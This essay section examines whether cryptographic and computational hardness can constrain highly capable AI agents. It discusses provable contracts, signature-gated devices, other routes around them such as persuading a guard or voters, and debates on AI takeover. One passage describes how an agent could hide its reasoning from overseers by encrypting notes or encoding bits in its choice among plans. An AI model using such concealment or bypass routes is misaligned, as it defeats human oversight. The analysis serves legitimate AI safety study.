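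On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that machine-checked proofs accompanied them. The main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the algebraic structure of the lattices behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. These lattices consist of k blocks of size n, and for fixed k the algorithm runs in n^O(log n) time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

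In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards with this algorithm. The speed-up appears only as n grows, while the standards keep n at 256 and increase k to gain security. But the cryptographers expect others to improve the attack, and Anthropic says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The company found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, the kind in Ajtai's and Regev's original theorems, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

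Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA said in its announcement, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but it did not describe them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the discoveries came from both OpenAI and Anthropic and are separate from the published lattice papers. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

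In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the advisory's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA had already recommended larger curves and long RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Google and Mozilla nevertheless announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, one of the most widely used 256-bit curves.

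## What cryptographic hardness would guarantee about a capable agent

If the ciphers and signature schemes that remain unbroken are as hard to break as cryptographers believe, then no agent, however good at planning, could expect to recover a random 128-bit key or forge a digital signature. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message, even when given signatures on many messages of its choice.

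An agent can't get around this definition by being intelligent. It runs on computers, so everything it does, including the programs it writes and the copies of itself it starts, amounts to one large computation. If no efficient algorithm can forge signatures, the agent can't either, even if it uses methods nobody has thought of. Worst-case hardness alone would not guarantee this.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

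In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to use limits of this kind to control AI systems far more capable than people. They assume that some of these systems will be hostile or in hostile hands, and write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

They propose putting dangerous equipment, such as nuclear weapons, biology laboratories and AI chips, under the control of "provable contracts". A provable contract is secure hardware that carries out an order only after checking that it obeys a formal rule. The rule may require a cryptographic signature, or a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its keys. Meta-contracts control who may change the rules, for instance by requiring a vote. *Provably Safe AI*, a LessWrong review of the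 paper, highlights one simple use, in which an AI could need digital coins to pay for its computing time, so that it stops unless people keep issuing them.

The AI may write the programs and the proofs, but people keep control of the proof checker. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but the program that checks it can be short. A checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, has only 300 lines of code. People can therefore use a checked proof without trusting the AI that found it.

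Proofs and signatures limit an agent in different ways. If the logic is sound, a false statement has no proof, so proving one is a planning task with no solution. Forging a signature is a task with a solution, because a valid signature exists for every order and an agent could find it by a lucky guess. Finding it in time without the key is thought to be infeasible, but nobody has proved that it is hard.

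This distinction weakens their argument that proof is the only path to safety, because a violation can exist and still be infeasible to find. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. But "nobody without the key can open this vault" is false if one counts lucky guesses, and the vault may still be safe in practice. Their own hardware relies on forgeries being too hard to find whenever it checks a signature.

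Supporters have since extended the proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a wider family of methods. These combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI's output against both. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that provable contracts will have to replace liability law because a highly capable AI could hide its origin. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev et al., 2026) proposes that AI systems attach a machine-checkable proof to each answer.

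### Conditions for the guarantee

Cryptographic hardness keeps an agent from its goal only if four things hold:

- the hardness assumption is true;
- the key is random and stays secret;
- the device behaves as its mathematical model predicts;
- every route to the goal passes through the hard step.

A capable agent might itself show that the assumption is false, and the attack on HAWK makes this a realistic possibility.

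Some protections don't need a hardness assumption. Suppose two parties share secret random numbers a and b, and the sender tags each message m with the remainder when a × m + b is divided by 11. With a = 3 and b = 4, message 5 gets the tag 8. An agent that sees this pair can't rule out any value of a, because each one fits with exactly one value of b. The tag for message 6 would be the remainder of 8 + a, so all 11 possible tags are equally likely. With a prime near 2^128 in place of 11, the agent's chance of forging a tag is about 1 in 2^128, whatever its computing power. But the parties must share a fresh secret b in advance for every message. Omohundro regrets that such methods see little practical use.

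A key also has to be hard to guess. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A long key is also easy to guess if a faulty generator can produce only 2^32 different ones, because a machine that tries a trillion keys a second would go through them all in about four milliseconds.

A cryptographic device may fail even if its key is good. A cryptographic scheme is a mathematical procedure, and its implementation is the program and the chip that carry it out. Programmers make implementation mistakes that are unrelated to the scheme itself, and language models can find some of them.

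Formal verification can remove many such mistakes by proving that a program meets its specification. People have done this for a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, but it took enormous effort. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems given only a specification produced both the code and a valid proof in 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His group is also verifying the messaging app Signal. Such proofs would show that a program implements its cryptographic scheme correctly, but not that the scheme is hard to break.

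A proof about a program also doesn't cover the physics of the chip. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program can't change a memory cell it never writes to, but in a real chip, activity in neighbouring cells can disturb that cell electrically and change its contents. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a list of research projects in 2024, *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*. In the discussion under it, Omohundro replies that a full solution will probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. He adds that any security claim holds only against a specified class of attackers.

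Another participant in that discussion, who had worked on security proofs in cryptography, is more doubtful. Even after decades of research, such proofs often turn out to be wrong or to use a definition of security that misses something important. The participant expects proofs about AI to be even harder.

### One extra action

The guarantee also depends on the other routes to the goal. In one planning task, a vault opens only for an order with a valid 512-bit signature. A public circuit with, say, a million gates checks the signature. As in the cipher task, the planner sets each bit and then computes the gates.

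| Action | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| set a signature bit to 0 or 1 | bit unset | the bit's value |
| compute a gate | values of its two inputs | value of its output |
| open the vault | signature valid | vault open |

If every gate is needed, the shortest plan has 512 + 1,000,000 + 1 = 1,000,513 steps. Anyone can check the plan quickly, but choosing the 512 bits without the private key means forging a signature.

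Suppose the domain also includes the action "ask the guard to open the vault", with the precondition "guard on duty" and the effect "vault open". If a guard is on duty, there is a one-step plan, and FF would find it immediately because the relaxed plan also has only one step. Forging the signature is as hard as before, but the agent no longer needs to do it.

If the agent has k routes to its goal, with costs c1 to ck, then reaching the goal costs it

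min(c1, c2, …, ck).

Raising the cost of a forgery from 2^128 to 2^256 operations makes no difference if an afternoon's conversation with the guard is enough.

The signature protects the vault only if "signature valid" is a landmark, a fact that becomes true in every plan. We can test this by removing every action that adds "signature valid" and checking whether the vault can still be opened, but in general that is as hard as planning itself. The delete relaxation gives a faster test that is sometimes inconclusive. If the relaxed task has no plan once those actions are removed, neither does the real one, so "signature valid" is a landmark. The original vault passes this test, and the vault with the guard fails it.

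However, the test covers only the actions on the list. If the designer forgets the guard, the vault passes even though the guard can still open it.

### Whether the model leaves something out

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety is largely about such omissions. He argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or mind. In his example, engineers verified the design of the landing computer for the Perseverance Mars rover, but this proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a transistor might fail. He also expects that a machine's owner would need continuous physical inspection to know that it matches the one described in the proof.

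Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 position paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. It may also allow for things that couldn't. For example, a model may include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. If every outcome the model allows is safe, so is the real one. The delete relaxation works the same way, since it permits every real plan as well as many impossible ones. Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a more cautious controller if observations don't match the model.

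Ammann's reply works well for uncertain quantities such as temperatures, but less well for missing actions, since a model that omits the guard does not cover everything that could happen. Monitoring may also come too late if a single action opens the vault. But Ammann claims less than some critics suppose. She recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and considers it unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

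Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the position paper, made similar objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that predicting the effects of DNA sequences on people would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed predicting those effects. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list approved sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those. This is a much better use of cryptography, because the machine only has to check that the list is genuine and that the ordered sequence is on it. Whether the approved sequences are safe still depends on the board.

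Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would build a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked, a project Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested. A co-author of the position paper accepted, with a deadline at the end of 2026. Before they settled the terms, another participant asked what would count as picking, and supposed that a robot arm taking the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket would not. Under that definition, a burglar could still open a provably unpickable lock with a stolen key. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10%, since no relevant project had started.

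Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the point about other routes more generally. It argues that the difficulty of factoring or the existence of one-way functions is often "among the least of the ...". Its evidence comes from the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which describe how the agency used software bugs, altered equipment and legal orders for private keys, without needing mathematical breakthroughs. This is evidence about human attackers, but an AI agent would have the same reason to choose the easiest route.

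Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree. They expect AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they want hardware to enforce precise conditions wherever a few people could now cause a catastrophe. This would take the decision away from those few people, but people would still write the rules and vote on changes to them. An agent that persuades enough voters can change the rules without forging a signature.

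### Which goals hardness can block

The table assumes that the first three conditions hold and that the agent has no easier route to the same goal.

| What the agent wants to do | Does cryptographic hardness prevent it? |
|---|---|
| make a device accept an order that no keyholder signed | yes (authentication) |
| read encrypted data without the key | yes (secrecy) |
| change a record without anyone noticing | yes (tamper evidence) |
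| persuade a keyholder to sign | no |
| move, build or destroy something | no |
| make a scientific discovery | generally no |

The same hardness could hide an agent's own computations. If an agent encrypts its notes, people checking it would have to find the key to read them. An agent might also hide a message in its choice among equally good answers. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, its choice can carry ten bits. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The agent could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Most planning tasks have many valid plans, so they would have to be specified much more narrowly. She would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

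Cryptographic fingerprints can reveal tampering with a log. If each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An agent can avoid this only by finding a different entry with the same fingerprint, which should be infeasible. But someone has to keep the latest fingerprint where the agent can't replace it, and compare it with the log.

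None of this guarantees that a device will keep working. An agent that cryptography prevents from giving a drone orders could still shoot it down, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. A device that erases its keys when someone tampers with it protects its secrets, but an agent trying only to disable the device can trigger the erasure on purpose.

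Research rarely involves finding a secret that someone chose at random. An agent looking for a better battery material may face a hard search, but nobody designed the problem to hide its answer, and any material that works will do. Research on breaking ciphers is an exception, because the hardness assumption is a claim about what that research can achieve.

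## The argument that hardness limits what AI agents can plan

Cryptography can block particular goals, such as forging a signed order. Some writers draw a much broader conclusion from complexity theory, that hard problems will hold back any AI system in most of what it tries to do. Applied to planning, their reasoning would be:

1. Planning is intractable in the worst case, as Bylander proved on the assumption that P and PSPACE differ.
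2. The tasks that matter in the world, such as running a company or designing a better computer, are planning tasks.
3. So no efficient agent can solve them, however intelligent it is.
4. So the plans of AI agents will stay limited.

These writers mostly discuss AI progress in general, and none of them makes the argument in exactly these steps. But planning is a good test of their reasoning, because its hardness theorem is strong and many tasks can be expressed in the planning language.

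### The case for a limit

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that an AI could not rapidly redesign itself into something vastly more intelligent. He writes that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, but exact calculations are still infeasible for systems with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows with the square of the system's size.

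Suppose that designing a mind is like this, so that the effort grows with the square of the intelligence one wants to reach. A team builds an AI twice as intelligent as itself. With the same time and equipment, this AI can put in twice the team's effort, so its successor is √2 times as intelligent as it is, a gain of about 40%. The next generation gains 19%, the one after that 9%, and all the gains together multiply the first AI's intelligence by

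2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2.

The process stops at a doubling. Naam also points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors help design the next ones, yet the time needed to double processor power has stayed about the same. In a follow-up essay, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam adds that many real problems are exponentially hard and that raising intelligence may be one of them.

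A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, uses chess to support this argument. For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line, even though computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If machine intelligence grew at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, its level after time T would be of order T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. The post's author, who has studied complexity theory in depth, finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but doesn't claim to know.

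Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied the idea to jobs. He wrote that people who work at the edge of what is computable need not fear for their jobs, because some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers.

The most general version of the argument is Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from an investment firm. It argues that nobody can prove theorems about what an intelligent system can do, because "intelligence" has no mathematical definition. Hardness does have one, and it applies to every possible program, including those nobody has thought of yet. Hard problems such as routing, satisfiability and packing also often arise naturally. The essay concludes that such problems will probably limit a superintelligent AI just as they limit people, and that engineers could deliberately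 use them to build stronger limits, as cryptographers do.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on guesses about future AI systems. If it worked, it would prove a limit on AI planning that forecasters can only estimate.

### What Naam relies on in 2026

Naam is still sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but his evidence has changed. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which he published in September 2026, starts from OpenAI's records of how its models do on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. On coding tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, the corresponding figure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are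 different, but he thinks this explains only part of the gap because the gap is so large.

He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sums up his case in four points. Two still concern diminishing returns in AI research, but none relies on complexity classes. The same post describes contrary evidence from METR, which guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR's report relies on data that Anthropic has not published, so outsiders can't check it. Still, both sides are now arguing about measurements. A measured rate of return can show whether progress is speeding up, but nobody has defined "designing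 intelligence" precisely enough for it to have a complexity class.

### Gwern's reconstruction

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern fills in the steps he thinks Naam and Myhrvold left out. He sets out five premises that together would imply that AI systems, even collectively, can have only small long-term effects. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise questionable or false.

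| Premise | Gwern's reply |
|---|---|
| Most tasks an agent needs to solve are in hard complexity classes. | The proofs concern exact, general methods in the worst case, and an agent can usually do without one of these. |
| An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small. | Programs have found a shortest tour of 85,900 cities. |
| The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than others can. | Better programs, special hardware and more computers can increase the size several times over. |
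| Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards. | In a competition, a slight edge can decide who wins. |
| Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. | Small advantages accumulate. |

He does not reply separately to the premise about small tasks, and the tour of 85,900 cities comes from his discussion of the first premise. He adds that the conclusion would be implausible even if no AI could solve larger tasks than a person can, because people could copy a program with human-level intelligence millions of times, which alone would change the world.

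Chess illustrates the last two premises well. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, while the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, was about 2882. On the standard formula, the program's expected score against him is

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The straight line that looks like diminishing returns on a rating chart is therefore compatible with near-certain victory over people. Something similar happens in long plans. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps completes 13% of its 200-step plans, and one that makes such a mistake on 0.1% of them completes 82%.

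Gwern also thinks that Myhrvold refutes himself by mentioning chess and Go, which are hard problems at which computers already beat everyone. The hardness theorems for these games concern boards of any size, not the standard boards, which strengthens the objection to using them to predict how well a program will play the ordinary game. Myhrvold's prediction about mathematics also looks less plausible now. Naam, who is no enthusiast for an intelligence explosion, writes in his 2026 article that AI systems are becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics.

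The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that if P and NP differ, this limits all ordinary computers and plausibly human brains too, so it does not show which is better. To defeat people, machines would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution; they would not have to solve every NP problem efficiently.

### From some tasks to the agent's tasks

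The planning argument first goes wrong when it applies the theorem to the agent's own tasks. Bylander's theorem means that every efficient algorithm fails on some STRIPS tasks, but the argument requires every efficient algorithm to fail on the tasks the agent actually has. The example of the delivery depots showed that these claims are very different.

Almost any problem can be written in STRIPS, so the fact that an agent's tasks are planning tasks doesn't show that they are hard. Even adding two numbers is a planning task, with one action for each entry in the addition table. To show that running a company is hard in the relevant sense, one would need a hardness proof for a family of company-running tasks and evidence that the hard ones occur in real companies.

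Naam's example of protein folding shows how much a problem's worst-case hardness can differ from its difficulty in practice. Theorists have proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models that allow any sequence of building blocks. Living cells contain only sequences that evolution has kept, largely because they fold reliably. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, accurately predicts the shapes of many natural proteins without having to handle arbitrary sequences.

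Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Gwern quotes a 2012 report by Rintanen on a Satellite task with 989,250 actions. Translating the task into SAT produced a formula with nearly 20 million variables. Rintanen's planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without undoing a single choice. Solvers of that period failed on random formulas at the phase transition that were a tiny fraction of this size.

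The Pebblebed essay describes a hard problem as one that no computational entity can efficiently solve, but leaves out the words "on every input". Its first example is finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, which programs have done for lists of tens of thousands of cities. The essay's argument is stronger for cryptography, where the hardness assumption covers nearly all randomly chosen keys.

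### Choosing an easier task

A planning competition assigns a planner its tasks and counts the failures, but an agent in the world can often choose what to attempt. An agent that wants to make money can pick any of thousands of businesses and drop those that turn out to be too complicated. An agent with a fixed goal may still have many ways to reach it. For the argument to work, all of these options would have to be hard for the agent.

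Suppose an agent has 20 possible routes to its goal, and each has a 90% chance of being too hard for it to plan. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are too hard is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the agent has about an 88% chance of having at least one route it can plan. It doesn't need to know in advance which one, because it can work on each for an hour and stop at the first plan it finds.

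An agent can also make a task easier by changing the world. Gwern mentions warehouses whose owners put lines or barcodes on the floor because robots navigate poorly. If a haulage company builds enough fuel stations, its deliveries change from Mystery tasks, where fuel is limited, to much easier Logistics tasks.

But the agent may have less choice than the number of routes suggests. If all 20 routes include the same signature check, their chances of success are not independent, and having 20 routes is no better than having one. Some goals, such as decrypting one particular message, leave no choice. An opponent may also close the easy routes as soon as the agent starts to use them. Anyone arguing that hardness limits a specific agent would have to show that its choice of routes to its goals is restricted in some such way, and the PSPACE-completeness of planning does not help to show that.

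### Approximate answers and more computing power

For many tasks, an answer slightly worse than the best one is acceptable. According to Gwern, by 2007 a program had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. On a tour of 40,000 kilometres, that is at most 19 extra kilometres, too few for most travellers to pay for the computing time needed to avoid them.

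This doesn't work for every hard problem. For instance, choosing an abstraction hierarchy for planning remains hard even if one accepts a plan several times longer than necessary. An agent can sometimes settle for part of a goal, such as delivering 95 parcels out of 100, but a goal like opening a vault can't be partly achieved, so a plan that fails at its last step may be worthless.

If a planner's running time doubles with each additional fact, a computer a thousand times as fast lets the same planner handle only ten more facts. This is the best support for the premise that a better agent can solve only slightly larger tasks. But a better method can lower the growth rate. If the growth rates that Rieffel and colleagues measured on graph-colouring tasks continue to hold, a thousand times as much computing time would let FF colour about six more vertices, while the SAT-based planner M could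 colour about 69 more.

Gwern points out that Naam's model of self-improvement also assumes fixed resources. The AI in this model can at most double its intelligence because every generation has the same time and hardware. With ten times as much hardware, and therefore ten times as much effort per generation, the ceiling would be ten times as high. Its height would depend on how much hardware the AI can get, and complexity theory doesn't determine how much that is or whether the ceiling is near human level.

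### Problems that are hard in practice

Complexity theorists can fairly reply that these objections would also apply to the many problems that are hard in practice, often with theoretical reasons to expect it. A program that beats every human player at Go still can't determine who would win from an arbitrary position under perfect play, and probably no feasible computer ever will. Programmers who learn that their problem is NP-hard are usually right to stop looking for a fast exact method. A complexity class is weak evidence about how hard a single task is, but reasonable evidence about a large and varied collection of tasks, especially if the hardness extends to approximate answers and random inputs.

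The cases in the earlier sections partly support this argument, as with ciphers and the larger Sokoban levels. But a problem's complexity class can also be a misleading guide to how hard particular instances are. The clearest example is the random routing maps, which were almost certainly easy even though the routing problem is NP-complete.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to derive a limit on AI from the computational complexity of learning rather than planning. They define a problem in which a learner sees samples of situations paired with human behaviour and has to produce a program that matches such behaviour at least somewhat better than chance. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method solves this problem in general, and conclude that nobody can create human-like intelligence this way in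 practice.

Guerzhoy replied later that year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that their proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers learners that must cope with essentially any distribution of situations and behaviour, whereas people produce data of a particular kind. Repairing it would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the fact that each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others. The planning argument has the same flaw, with tasks in place of distributions. The theorem shows that no learner can succeed on all distributions, but AI developers only need one that succeeds on the kind people produce.

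### Unpredictability

Missing information may be a more serious limit on long plans than computational hardness. STRIPS assumes that the planner knows the initial state and the exact effect of every action, but a general with unlimited computing power would still not know what the enemy will do next month.

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems will surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking and software engineering. But they expect superior intelligence to matter less as plans get longer. In weather forecasting, complex models do much better than simple ones for some days ahead, but beyond that they are no more useful than the seasonal average. They think business and politics are similar, so an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

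They also point out that an AI trying to take power would face people with AI tools of their own. Those people could use systems that only do short tasks to match its skills other than long-term planning, so it could win only if that planning gave it a large advantage.

For evidence about people, they cite cognitive ability tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, though they earned only a third as much. This suggests that being a good chief executive depends on something other than what the tests measure. The results are weak evidence about systems far outside the human range, because companies have never had such a system available to run them.

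Barak and Edelman also argue that the longer a task is, the less a system has to learn from in training. If a system learns by trial and error, gets a reward only at the end, and has a 5% chance at each step of entering a dead end, about six attempts in 1,000 survive 100 steps and about 35 in a million survive 200. Programs have found ways around this in some domains, for example by practising on easier Sokoban levels first, but a company can't replay a year of business thousands of times. The fastest recent progress has been in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and systems can practise repeatedly. That fits their distinction between short and long tasks.

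The argument is weaker against an agent that corrects its plans as it goes. A ship's captain can't forecast the weather three weeks ahead but can still cross an ocean by watching the sky and changing course. Gwern makes a related point with a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, if a supplier is unreliable, a company can keep more stock instead of predicting every delay.

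A commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that beats people, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. This repeats the point about free choice, which has less force here. In a STRIPS task, an agent can check a plan before acting, so it knows when it has found a good one. In an unpredictable world, one of its strategies may well win, but it may be unable to tell which. It would have to prefer plans that still work if some of its predictions fail, and people can make such plans too.

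### What hardness results do support

If P and PSPACE differ, no agent can solve every planning task efficiently, even with the help of other programs or copies of itself. Gwern accepts this much, and writes that complexity classes show at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent".

It also follows that nobody can guarantee an agent will solve every solvable planning problem in a reasonable time. A developer can give such a guarantee for a particular domain, such as Logistics, by proving that a method always works there. For other domains, the developer can only test the agent on tasks like those it will meet. Good results support predictions about similar tasks but may be weak evidence about different ones.

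The same limit applies to the people who supervise an agent. To check whether the agent could ever bring about a forbidden state, they must determine whether a plan for reaching that state exists, and no efficient test can do this correctly in every case. They can use tests that are sometimes inconclusive, such as the delete relaxation, or restrict the agent to actions that make the question easy. An agent with 20 harmless actions may be easy to check, but one that can run any program on the internet will not be.

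Finally, people can design tasks to resist planners. Bylander's theorem guarantees that hard tasks exist, but it doesn't show how to construct one that a given agent will fail. Cipher tasks come much closer to providing one, if the cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe and the agent can't reach its goal without the key.
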